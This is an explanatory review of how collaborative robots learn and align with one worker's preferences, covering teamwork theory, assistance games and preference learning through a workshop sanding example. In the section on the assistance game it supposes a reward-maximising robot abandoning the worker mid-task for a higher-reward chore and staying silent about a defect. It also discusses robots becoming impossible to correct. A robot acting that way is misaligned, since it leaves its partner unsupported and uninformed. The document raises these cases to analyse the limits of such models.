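# Aligning a Robot with One Person's Preferences in Shared Tasks

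## What is human-robot collaboration, and what counts as a preference?

Human-robot collaboration is work in which a person and a robot act in the same space on a task whose outcome depends on both. Examples include a robot arm passing parts to a fitter at an assembly bench and a machine steadying a plank while a carpenter saws it. Most such tasks can be done well in several ways, and people differ over which they prefer. For instance, one fitter may like to put on all the brackets before inserting any screws, while another finds that order frustrating. Aligning a robot with one person means getting it to do the task in whichever workable way that person would choose.

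Much of the research comes from manufacturing. In *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Fant-Male and Pieters (2025) analysed 80 studies published since 2018 and found that output jumped after 2021. They link this to the European Commission's proposal that year for "Industry 5.0", a vision of industry that puts workers' well-being ahead of technology for its own sake. They also distinguish human-centred design, which fits a machine to people in general, from user-centred design, which fits it to the particular person using it.

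Remote control, or teleoperation, falls outside the definition because a person somewhere else moves the robot and mainly decides how the job gets done, even if software helps with the motions. A robot working alone selects its own actions, but nobody else's actions shape the result while it works. It may still have a preference to satisfy, such as an owner's wish to have towels folded in thirds. But it lacks the mutual dependence of collaboration, in which the person's next movement depends on the robot's last one, and a robot that misjudges what its partner wants gets in the way of the partner's own work.

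Very little of what household robots do in late 2026 is collaboration, because the resident hands over a chore such as laundry and leaves. Human operators control some of these robots, while others now do some chores autonomously in ordinary homes. The San Francisco startup Tau Robotics sends humanoid robots to clean homes for $30 an hour, and a person operates each robot from a central location with help from AI, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) reported in August that the pilot is open to 1,000 households and that each machine costs $50,000 to make. In early December the company was still selecting its customers, according to Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*. The company 1X sells its humanoid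 NEO for about $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset runs it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Memo, a robot from the American company Sunday, is more autonomous. This autumn it folded 1,860 garments over 121 sessions in 20 homes that were new to it, with no remote operation for 99.8% of the working time, as 周 (2026) reported in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. In China, the first 100 SeeLight S1 robots entered household testing in the spring. They can heat and serve a breakfast on a spoken command, though Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, relay complaints that folding one garment takes more than ten minutes.

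### A box, a sander and two heights

Most of what follows uses the example of a robot arm in a workshop that holds a wooden box while a worker sands it face by face. The robot can hold the box at about the height of the worker's waist or chest, and the box comes out smooth either way. One worker wants it low, so they can lean on the sander with some body weight, and another wants it high, so they can see the grain without stooping, but neither has told the robot.

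The *goal* of the task is a box with every face smooth to a given grade. The *preference* is the worker's ranking of the acceptable ways to get there. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard test) for simulated robot arms that handle household objects, treats a preference as a variable independent of the goal, one that constrains how the robot achieves the goal but never replaces it. To check that something is a preference, we can swap one worker's for another's and see whether the finished box still passes inspection. If holding the box high leaves its lower edge rough, height is no longer a matter of preference for that edge, because the goal determines it.

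However, this check depends on how the goal is stated. A customer who orders a box with no visible sanding marks makes the finish part of the goal, while another customer would leave it to the worker's taste. People who design such tasks therefore decide, often without saying so, how much room there is for anyone's preference.

*Ability* is what the person can do: reach, strength, eyesight, skill, comprehension of instructions. A worker with a stiff shoulder may sand low because sanding high hurts, and a camera would record the same behaviour from someone who simply likes sanding there. Ability also changes. Fant-Male and Pieters separate differences between people, which are mostly stable, from changes in one person over time, such as fatigue, stress and growing competence. A worker who was happy to sand at chest height at nine in the morning may want the box at waist height by three, even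 though their opinion about sanding hasn't changed. Fant-Male and Pieters describe a collaborative polishing experiment in which a high level of robot assistance helped people recover from fatigue but made them less aware of what was happening around the work. Whether a tired worker would accept that trade-off depends on their preferences, which can't be determined by measuring fatigue.

This confusion has practical consequences. A large share of the studies in the review adapt the robot to a worker's performance or fatigue. Other studies address preferences, mostly about the order of steps, the design of the interface and the means of communication. A factory robot can therefore count as "personalised" because it responds to how fast someone works, even if it ignores how that person would like to work.

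*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks of robots that adapt to their users, lists preferences and habits separately among the things such a robot may store. It defines a preference as an inclination, for instance towards a certain style of interaction, and a habit as a recurring pattern of behaviour or timing that lets the robot predict what comes next. Suppose a worker always begins with the lid because the clamp on an old bench, since scrapped, made that convenient. The robot can use this habit to predict reliably that the worker will start with the lid, but the worker might choose to start elsewhere if asked.

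Suppose the robot has watched a worker sand three boxes, all held low. If the worker simply prefers that height, the robot can raise the box for one awkward face and the worker will put up with it. If the worker has a shoulder problem, raising the box does harm. If the low position is only a habit, offering a higher one might help. The behaviour looks the same in each case, and watching a fourth low box would do little to identify the cause, but offering the higher position or asking the worker might.

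### How, with what skill, and which object

Li and colleagues sort preferences by the part of the job they constrain and illustrate each kind with the same household instruction, "put the mug on the table".

A *motion preference* is about the path the robot takes and how it moves. For example, the person may want the robot to avoid the part of the table where a laptop sits. The robot then has to keep both its hand and the mug away from that area during the whole movement, even when neither is near the table's surface. Wanting the robot to speed up is also a motion preference.

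A *skill preference* concerns how the robot carries out one step. For example, if the person wants the mug's handle to face outward, the robot must rotate the mug as it sets it down, but its path across the kitchen can stay the same. Wanting the robot to pick up the mug by its handle instead of its rim is another skill preference.

The remaining kind of preference concerns which object or place the robot selects. Li and colleagues call it a *user profile*, because the robot gets background about the person and should infer the choice from it. In their example, the person "prefers to protect table surfaces", so the robot should set the mug on a coaster. The profile doesn't mention mugs or coasters, so the robot has to make an inference that "handle outward" does not require.

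The benchmark contains 37 single preferences: 8 motion preferences, 14 skill preferences and 15 profile preferences. Fifteen people rated them for real-world plausibility, giving an average of 8.35 out of 10. Each preference had to be expressible in language, leave the goal unchanged, allow automatic scoring and carry over from one task to another. These conditions allow clean measurement but exclude many everyday preferences. Li and colleagues do not model preferences that a robot would have to infer from past interactions or those that people signal without words, such as when a worker silently bends towards a lower box.

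The same categories still apply at the bench. How quickly the arm turns the box to its next face is a matter of motion, the height and angle at which it holds the box are matters of skill, and which of two boxes comes first is a choice of object. Shared work adds preferences about who does which part and when, which seldom arise for an arm alone in a simulated kitchen. One system in Fant-Male and Pieters' review learns the order in which a person likes to do the steps of a task and reorders the robot's actions to match.

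### The same task in formal terms

In robot learning research, the *state* is the part of the situation that matters to the task at a given moment, such as the height of the box, which faces are smooth and where the worker's hands are. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as raise the box, lower it, turn it or hold still.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. "If the face is smooth, turn the box; otherwise hold it still at waist height" is a crude but complete policy. Researchers usually write a policy as π(a | s), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. The policies that Li and colleagues test take in two camera images, one of the scene and one from the robot's hand, and a line of text stating the task and the preference. They output the next movement. If such a policy works correctly, changing the preference in the text changes the movements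 but not the end result.

Researchers represent what a person wants with a *reward function*, which scores situations and actions. In the sanding task, each smooth face could earn ten points, minus one point for every ten centimetres between the height of the box and the height the worker likes. If the low position is 90 centimetres from the floor and the high one is 120, holding the box high for a worker who likes it low loses three points per face, far less than the ten points earned for finishing the face. The formula combines the goal and the preference with different weights, and whoever picks the weights decides how much of one the robot will give up for the other.

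A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task or directing the robot through it. For example, the worker might take hold of the arm and guide it through one whole box, producing a sequence of states and actions. The recording contains no scores, so the reward function behind the worker's movements has to be inferred afterwards, using methods described in a later section.

Until that happens the robot is uncertain, and its *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possibilities. Before the first box, it might assign 50% to "this worker likes it low" and 50% to "high". With the scores above, holding the box at 90 centimetres then loses an expected 1.5 points per face (half of three), and so does holding it at 120. The midpoint of 105 loses 1.5 points whichever sort of worker turns up, so the robot has no reason to favour any of the three heights. If the worker then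 nudges the box downward, the belief might move to 80% for low. The expected loss becomes 0.6 points at 90 centimetres and 2.4 at 120, and stays at 1.5 in the middle, so a modest amount of evidence is enough to make the low position clearly best. There is still a one-in-five chance that the robot is wrong about this worker, which gives it a reason to keep watching.

### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

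The box can end up at the right height in more than one way, depending on who starts the change and what the robot retains afterwards. Andriella and colleagues distinguish these ways with three words that people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech.

In *customisation*, the user starts the change and specifies it. The worker types 90 centimetres into a control panel, or chooses the robot's voice from a menu, and the setting stays until the user changes it. This is easy to understand and leaves the user in charge, but it takes time and some technical confidence, so it works badly for people who have little of either.

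In *adaptation*, the robot starts the change in response to its surroundings and need not keep any record of the individual. For example, a robot might lower its voice in a noisy room, or its arm might sink a little whenever it senses a downward push, no matter who is pushing. Designers often build such behaviour from data about a whole population, and Andriella and colleagues warn that it tends to reflect assumptions about an average user who may not resemble anyone who works with the robot.

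In *personalisation* the robot again starts the change, but bases it on what it has inferred about one person. It stores these inferences in a *user model*, which represents that person's preferences, abilities and habits and is updated over time. One of their examples is an assistive robot that fits its reminders to an older person's daily routine. The sanding robot personalises if it starts Tuesday's first box at waist height because this worker sanded low on Monday, and starts at chest height when a colleague takes over the next shift.

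Andriella and colleagues present these as regions on a continuum, since one robot may do all of them in a single afternoon. People also differ in which they prefer. Fant-Male and Pieters describe a study on adjusting a robot's speed and its distance from the user. People with experience of collaborative robots were happy to tune the settings by hand, while novices preferred the system to choose. Someone can thus have one preference about the height of the box and another about who sets it.

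Personalisation in this strict sense requires a lasting model of the person, which a robot can build only over repeated encounters. According to Andriella and colleagues, a short encounter allows little more than adaptation. A robot that adjusts well to a worker while handling a single box, but starts afresh the next day, has only adapted. They also observe that most interactions studied in the field are brief and confined to one narrow task, so much of the evidence about "personalised" robots comes from sessions too short for personalisation.

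## Is a robot that adapts to one person a teammate?

A robot with a good user model could hold every box at the height its worker likes and still let them keep sanding a cracked panel, because it wasn't designed to report cracks. We would expect a human colleague to point out the crack. Since about 1990, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to explain what makes people partners in a task, and we can use their accounts to judge how far personalisation gets a robot towards teamwork.

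### Acting together

Strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to one another without walking together. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, borrows this example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert to show that coordination alone does not make a shared activity. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, list the criteria in his original 1992 account of "shared cooperative activity" as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support.

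At the sanding bench, responsiveness means that the robot turns the box when the worker lifts the sander, and the worker waits until the box has stopped moving. Commitment to the joint activity means that each intends that the two of them sand the box, not just to do their own part. Mutual support means that each is ready to help the other do theirs. Hoffman (2003) points out in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* that Bratman requires only a commitment to help in at least some relevant circumstances. The partners' sub-plans must also mesh. If the worker plans to begin with the lid and the robot plans to present the base, they can't both carry out their plans, even though both intend the box to be sanded.

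In his later version, Bratman derives much of this from the ordinary rationality of planning. If I intend that we travel to Boston together and you can't manage your luggage, my plan gives me a reason to carry some of it. Gilbert holds that acting together also creates obligations between the partners. Bratman disagrees, and imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand readers who insist that they owe each other nothing but still play well together. If he is right, a robot's inability to have obligations would not by itself rule it out as a partner. The robot would still need something that functions as an intention, although Bratman allows that different psychological mechanisms could fill that role.

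Computer scientists were more interested in what happens when things go wrong. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes two drivers, A and B, driving in convoy because only A knows the way to B's home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does. But if A realises he doesn't know the way, nothing in that arrangement stops him from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. Even if both are considerate, B may see A make an odd turn, conclude that A has given up, and make other plans.

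*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) defines this kind of commitment as a *joint persistent goal*. Partners who share such a goal, *p*, mutually believe that *p* is not yet true and that both want it. Each must keep pursuing *p* unless they privately conclude that it is achieved or impossible, in which case they must try to make that mutually known. This lasts until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, that it is impossible, or that their reason for wanting it has gone. The duty to tell a partner that the goal is lost therefore follows from the definition of the commitment. A robot that detects a crack too deep to sand out may stop trying to make that face smooth, but it must then try to make the problem known to its partner. Cohen and Levesque argue that this extra communication lets partners share the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

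Grosz and Kraus wanted a theory that also covers incomplete plans. In their example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes the lasagne and they make the dessert together. Neither needs to know the other's recipe in detail, but they can't both use the same pan at once. To have a collaborative plan, they need a mutual belief, possibly partial, about how to do the task, and individual or joint plans for its parts. Each must also intend that the dinner gets made and that the other succeeds. Grosz and Kraus call this *intending-that*, as opposed to intending to do something oneself. It gives Kate a reason to speak up if she sees that Dan is about to run out of pans.

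Grosz and Kraus impose a weaker duty to communicate than Levesque and colleagues do. A partner who can no longer do their part will say so if they believe it will help the group succeed. A partner who drops out may or may not explain, depending on what else they care about, such as being invited to cook again. They observe that people vary in this and that designers can build computer agents to behave either way. I see little reason to build a workbench robot that stays silent when it drops out.

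### An engineering version, and an objection

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) turned similar ideas into requirements for machines in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. Partners enter a "Basic Compact", an often tacit agreement to work together. They must keep renewing it and signal when they leave it. They must be able to predict each other. They must be *directable*, meaning that each can deliberately change what the other is doing as priorities shift. And they must maintain *common ground*, the shared knowledge and assumptions they use to interpret each other's signals.

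In one of their aviation examples, automation can compensate for ice on a wing without the crew noticing. When it nears the limit of what it can correct, the pilots have to take over an aircraft already in trouble. A sanding arm that pushes harder and harder to steady a loose box, without alerting the person, would create the same problem on a smaller scale.

They also warn that making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable, and that the more it adapts to an operator's style, the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt in turn. A worker who has learned to brace for a box at 90 centimetres is worse off, at least briefly, when the robot updates its estimate of the worker's preference and presents the next one at 105, even if the new height suits the worker better.

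In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into such a compact, though they could imagine machines joining as a young child or a novice does. Language models have since made it much easier for a machine to ask what someone meant or to say that it is struggling, but they alone do not give the machine the commitment that the compact requires.

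Other researchers reject the goal of building robot teammates. In 2007, they compared robots with what research on human teams had found a successful teammate needs. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them from the team. They added that robotics had adopted this goal without properly considering what the people in the team would need.

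This argument combines a claim about what robots are with a prediction about how people will react, and the replies mostly address the mental models. *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, by Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, presents a computational framework that gives robots shared mental models to improve coordination with people. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, makes interdependence central to designing robots that are meant to work less like tools and more like teammates. Neither approach gives a robot a sense of self. That may not matter on Bratman's account if another mechanism serves the same function. But a sense of self is plausibly part of why we trust a colleague to keep a promise when it becomes inconvenient, and a shared model of the task does not replace that. The prediction about rejection is empirical, and the later section on team performance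 discusses it.

### The assistance game

The most influential formal model of a robot helping one person makes no attempt to describe a team in any of these senses. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and consists of

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

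S is the set of states, Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions open to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. Θ is the set of possible preferences, here "low" and "high", and θ is this worker's actual preference. R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward function, which depends on θ. P₀ is the probability distribution over starting states and preferences, and both players know P₀. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards.

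At the start, the human observes θ and the robot does not. At each step both see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies is the one that maximises the expected total

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ].

The robot therefore tries from the outset to maximise a score it can't yet calculate. Maximising that score differs from copying the person's wants. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, a robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

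The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach. In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would infer a real preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The mixed choice yields 51 in total and the staples yield 92(1 − θ), so by symmetry the mixed choice is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

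A worker at the bench could do the same by pushing the box further down than they need, to make their preference clear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot estimated the reward more accurately and behaved better after demonstrations chosen to teach than after demonstrations that simply collected the most reward. An algorithm played the human, so the result shows what a person has reason to do but not whether real people do it. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games and again found that the human teaches and that the robot does better when it treats the human's actions as teaching.

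A robot that doesn't expect a person to teach it through their actions can become impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person and a robot building one of two block shapes. At one point, shape A requires the next block at the side, while shape B allows it at the side or on top. The person wants A and places a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is acting as if alone calculates that someone building B would have done this half the time. If it gave A a probability of *b* beforehand, it now gives A at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*). Starting from 0.3, that comes to 0.46, so the robot still considers B more likely and finishes B. Placing the block on top would also have led to B, so no move gets the person A. A robot that expects to be taught would conclude that the person wants A, because someone who wanted B could have made that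 clear by placing the block on top.

The robot has reason to ask. With the scores used earlier, a robot that gives "low" and "high" equal probability loses an expected 1.5 points per face by guessing, or 9 points on a box with six faces if the worker gives no other sign. If we deduct one point for the annoyance of a question, asking is better by 8 points. But if only one face is left and the robot is 80% sure of "low", guessing loses an expected 0.6 points, less than the deduction for asking, so the robot should guess.

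In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on this principle that also considers whether the user could correct a wrong guess. If our worker can push the arm to the right height before starting to sand, and doing so loses half a point, then guessing loses an expected quarter of a point and the robot doesn't need to ask. On a benchmark of household tasks with a language model playing the user, their assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences. A model specially trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new assistant also did somewhat better than one that always asked.

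Simpler rules for deciding when to ask can fail. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal, measured as entropy, exceeds a penalty for interrupting. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same whether the robot is evenly split between 90 and 91 centimetres or between 90 and 120, though a mistake in the first case would be a thirtieth as serious. It is also hard to score robots that ask questions. *PACT* (2026) divides the share of steps on which a robot helped correctly by one plus its questions per step. A robot that helps correctly on nine of ten steps after asking five questions scores 0.6, while one that helps correctly on seven without asking scores 0.7. This scoring may suit a worker who hates interruptions, but not one whose boxes are expensive.

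Sometimes the robot should wait. Suppose it must clamp the box on one of two faces, and the clamp leaves a mark. Unlike a wrong height, a mark on the face the worker wanted to display is not easy to fix. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) proposes that an agent unsure of the reward should carry on with useful plans but pause to find out more before taking a step that would eliminate options.

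### How much teamwork is in the game?

The game is strongest on responsiveness, because each player's best action depends on what the other has done, and the worker also takes the robot's current belief into account. Support follows from the shared reward. If the sander snags, the robot gains by steadying the box, because its only reward is how things turn out for the worker. Bratman bases this kind of help on intentions rather than payoffs, but at the bench it would look much the same.

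Meshing sub-plans and common ground are harder. The optimal pair of policies is the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human's policy. The game also assumes that both players know P₀, so the worker can work out what the robot believes, whereas real workers have to guess. Much of what Klein and colleagues ask of a machine, such as making its status and intentions obvious, would create knowledge that the game assumes the players already have. The worker may not even know θ. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model a person who is still learning what they like by trying things, as a new worker might try both heights. They found that a person who does better alone does not always do better with the robot's help, because the result also depends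 on how well the person's choices reveal what they have learned.

Commitment is mostly missing. Suppose that when the worker is halfway through sanding a face of the box, the robot calculates that sweeping up dust would now earn more reward than holding the box. Its best policy is to put the box down and sweep. If the reward function penalizes abandoning the worker, the robot will stay, but only because of the penalty, and it would leave for a large enough gain elsewhere. The duty to report a crack also depends on the reward. The robot will tell the worker if it can and if wasted sanding counts against the reward. This is close to Grosz and Kraus's relaxed version and well short of what Levesque and colleagues require. Designers can, and probably should, add a rule that the arm never lets go without warning, but the rule would come from them and not from the game.

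In the basic game, the robot and the worker can disagree about facts but not about what counts as a good result, because the only standard is the worker's θ. If the robot senses that the lower edge is still rough and the worker thinks it is smooth, the robot has reason to say so. Klein and colleagues expect teammates to negotiate goals when circumstances change, but the goal in this game is fixed. A fixed goal is reasonable for a robot that helps someone eat, but less so for one that shares a job with a worker and has been given its own instructions about quality.

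The robot also has no duties to anyone else. It takes account of the customer, or a colleague at the next bench who breathes the dust, only as far as this worker cares about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that serves several people with competing objectives as an interesting extension, but their game has one human.

A robot that played this game perfectly would be an excellent assistant, more attentive than many human ones. I would still hesitate to call it a teammate, because that could lead the worker to rely on a commitment the robot doesn't have.

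### What the robot could align with

The game also leaves open what θ stands for. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the candidates include a person's instructions and the intentions behind them, and few researchers want a machine that follows instructions extremely literally. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists that paper's other candidates: revealed preferences (those a person's choices show), informed preferences, interests and values. It reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since they may be misinformed, harmful or adapted to circumstances. For a shared task, the four candidates that matter most are what the person says, what they do, what they would want on reflection, and the goal of the task.

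A worker's instructions, actions and considered preferences can conflict with one another and with what the task requires. At the start of a shift, the worker tells the robot to keep the box low, at 90 centimetres. By mid-afternoon the light is poor, and they keep pulling the box up to 120 to see the grain. They have had shoulder trouble after long afternoons of working high, and if reminded of this, they would choose 105 and a lamp. The lower edge is still rough and will fail inspection unless the robot turns the box upside down, a position the worker finds awkward and has not asked for.

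A robot aligned with the instruction stays at 90, one aligned with behaviour goes up to 120, one aligned with the worker's considered wishes stops at 105 and suggests the lamp, and one aligned with the goal turns the box over. Asking "low or high?" would not settle which to follow, because the worker would be giving another instruction while squinting at the grain and not thinking about their shoulder. A later section discusses which should take priority, but a designer who writes down a single θ has already partly decided.

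## How does a robot learn what one person prefers?

The robot has to infer the value of θ for a particular worker from evidence, usually by *inverse reinforcement learning*. Designers first write down how a person with given preferences would probably behave. The robot then calculates which preferences best explain what the worker did.

### From behaviour to belief

The robot needs to describe each way of doing the task in numbers, which researchers call *features*. For one way of holding the box, they might be its height, its distance from the worker and the speed at which the arm turns it. The robot assumes that the worker gives each feature a weight, positive for things they like and negative for things they dislike, and that the weighted features add up to a score:

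R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … = w · φ(ξ).

Here ξ is the option, φ(ξ) is its list of features, and w is the list of weights, which replaces θ. The robot can measure the features but not the weights.

The choice of features limits what the robot can learn. If the feature is height, a negative weight means that lower is always better. For a worker who likes 90 centimetres, the designers need a different feature, such as the distance from 90. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, consider a weighted sum reasonable because the features themselves can be as complex as necessary. In their experiments with real robots, a neural network extracted the features from sample movements. But if no feature captures what the worker cares about, such as glare off the wood, the robot will attribute the worker's choices to something it does measure.

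People also make mistakes and get distracted, so the robot assumes only that they choose better options more often:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′)),

where the sum covers every option on offer. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and their choices reveal nothing. As β grows, they almost always choose the option with the higher score. The robot then updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

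P(w | choice) ∝ P(choice | w) × P(w).

The robot multiplies the probability it gave each set of weights by how likely the person's choice would be under those weights, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

Suppose the robot considers only "likes low" and "likes high" and gives each a probability of 0.5. For simplicity, the height a worker likes scores 1, the other height scores 0, and β is 1. A worker who likes the box low will then choose the low position with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. One who likes it high will choose the low position with probability 1/(e + 1), or 0.27. The first probability is e (about 2.72) times the second, so each choice of "low" multiplies the odds on "likes low" by e. The probability the robot gives "likes low" rises from 0.5 to 0.73 after one such choice, 0.88 after two and 0.95 after three. If the worker then chooses the high position for the fourth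 box, the probability falls back to 0.88.

These numbers depend heavily on β, which the designers usually have to guess. At β = 3, a single low choice raises the belief to 0.95, even if the worker only chose that position because the sander's cord had snagged. At β = 0.1, the robot would need thirty low choices to become that confident. The calculation also treats each choice as separate evidence. If the worker never thinks to change the height, the robot counts three low boxes as three pieces of evidence when they reflect one habit. The robot also cannot discover that the worker has a stiff shoulder if its only hypotheses are two preferences. The next section discusses how well observing more of the same behaviour can distinguish such explanations.

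A single β also implies that the person pays equal attention to every feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, point out that someone teaching a robot to carry a knife through a kitchen may steer carefully round the stove but not always keep the blade away from people. A worker guiding the arm may likewise attend to the height of the box and ignore how fast it turns. The robot could then mistake an accidental speed for a preferred one. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own β and set it to zero when they assume the person ignored that feature.

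### What different kinds of evidence cost and reveal

Merker and colleagues note that the same update works for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and language. Designers only need to specify how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis.

When a worker demonstrates a movement, the alternatives are all the other paths along which they could have guided the arm. A single demonstration therefore contains information about height, speed and order at once. *TacStyle* (2026), a paper on robots with a sense of touch, notes that demonstrations and corrections can convey rich preferences but often require considerable effort and expertise. Merker and colleagues compared two groups of 12 people. One group guided a robot arm by hand, and the other chose between pairs of simulated movements. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 31.7 for guiding and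 3.8 for choosing. Overall workload was 24.2 for guiding and 17.4 for choosing, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Comparisons therefore clearly reduce physical effort, but it is less clear that they reduce mental effort.

In a comparison, the robot shows two ways of doing the task and the person picks one. At the bench, picking "low" over "high" multiplies the odds by e, as before. The worker needs no skill with robots, but each choice gives the robot at most one bit of information, enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. The robot therefore needs many answers if it has several features to learn.

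In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Painting Combining Preference-Based Optimization and Dynamic Motion Primitives* (Cella, Ristic and colleagues, 2026), the session to learn each person's preferences took about an hour, including cleaning. The setup closely resembles our sanding bench. A robot arm held a curved panel of about one square metre and turned it to follow the painter's hand. Three settings were adjustable: how long the job took, how quickly the robot responded and how much it amplified the hand's rotation. Each of the 15 participants painted the panel 15 times, using food colouring instead of paint. After each run they judged whether it was better than, as good as or worse than their best so far. An algorithm fitted a score to these judgements and used it to propose the next settings, sometimes trying unfamiliar ones in case they were better.

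Participants settled on paces ranging from about 14 to 50 seconds per run. The sideways spread of their hand positions was 29 to 73% smaller than when the robot held the panel still. However, Cella and colleagues did not compare the personal settings with one sensible setting for everyone, so much of this benefit may come from having a robot that turns the panel. An hour of comparisons might be worthwhile for someone who will paint such panels for months, but not for a single afternoon's work.

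A robot can learn from corrections a person makes during the work. If the arm is about to hold the box at 120 centimetres and the worker pushes it down to 90, the robot can treat this as a choice of 90 over 120, though the worker may have liked 85 even better. Wang (2026) takes this approach in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assuming that the corrected motion is better than the planned one but not necessarily the best possible.

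Wang also uses the timing of the correction. If a worker lets the box rise from 90 centimetres and stops it at 110, the robot was probably doing worse and worse on the way up. Wang tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The corrected motion worked particularly well for inferring where the person wanted the object, while the seconds before the correction were more useful for predicting when the person would intervene. In tuning runs, predictions based on those seconds were off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.18 seconds for predictions based on the corrected motion. The method worked about as well for people whose corrections it had never seen, which suggests that much of what it learned was common to everyone rather than specific to one person. Wang has not yet tested whether a robot that uses these estimates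 needs fewer corrections.

Pushing the arm down also moves the box closer to the worker's body and perhaps away from the lamp, so the robot can't tell which change the worker wanted. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) adds a second kind of correction, in which the person moves an object in the scene while the robot's motion stays the same. If the worker moves only the lamp, the lamp must be the reason for the change. Ngui and colleagues found that these edits separated features and taught preferences that moving the robot alone could not, including preferences about the relationships between objects.

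Spoken instructions take the least effort and can convey things that no movement would show. To learn from "lower, please", the robot must estimate how likely each kind of worker is to say it. If someone who likes low boxes is five times as likely to say it as someone who likes high ones, hearing it multiplies the odds that the worker likes low boxes by five, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.83. That ratio is hard to estimate because a worker who usually likes high boxes may also say "lower" to reach one awkward edge.

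An instruction may also cover fewer situations than it seems to. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections to make a simulated arm follow a preference set by the researchers, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The system eventually learned the preference, but before then, changes in the scene could expose errors that earlier corrections had not fixed. Small differences in degree are also hard to put into words. *TacStyle* notes that robots that use touch still mostly use language to specify separate tasks, rather than preferences that vary continuously, such as how firmly to press.

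### Choosing the next question

If a robot can ask only a few questions, it should ask the ones that will teach it most. The standard measure is *information gain*:

I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain on average if the robot already knew their preferences, because people sometimes choose the option they like less. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but that the person can give reliably.

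At the bench, a robot with an even belief has no idea how the worker will answer "90 or 120?", so the first term is 1 bit. At β = 1, the worker's unreliability accounts for 0.84 bits, leaving a gain of 0.16 bits, and at β = 3 the gain rises to 0.72. Asking "90 or 91?" gains only about 0.0002 bits at β = 1, because the worker barely cares about the difference and will answer almost at random. Once the belief in "likes low" has reached 0.95, even "90 or 120?" gains only 0.03 bits, because the robot can largely predict the answer. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) describes the ideal question as a balance between similarity and distinctness.

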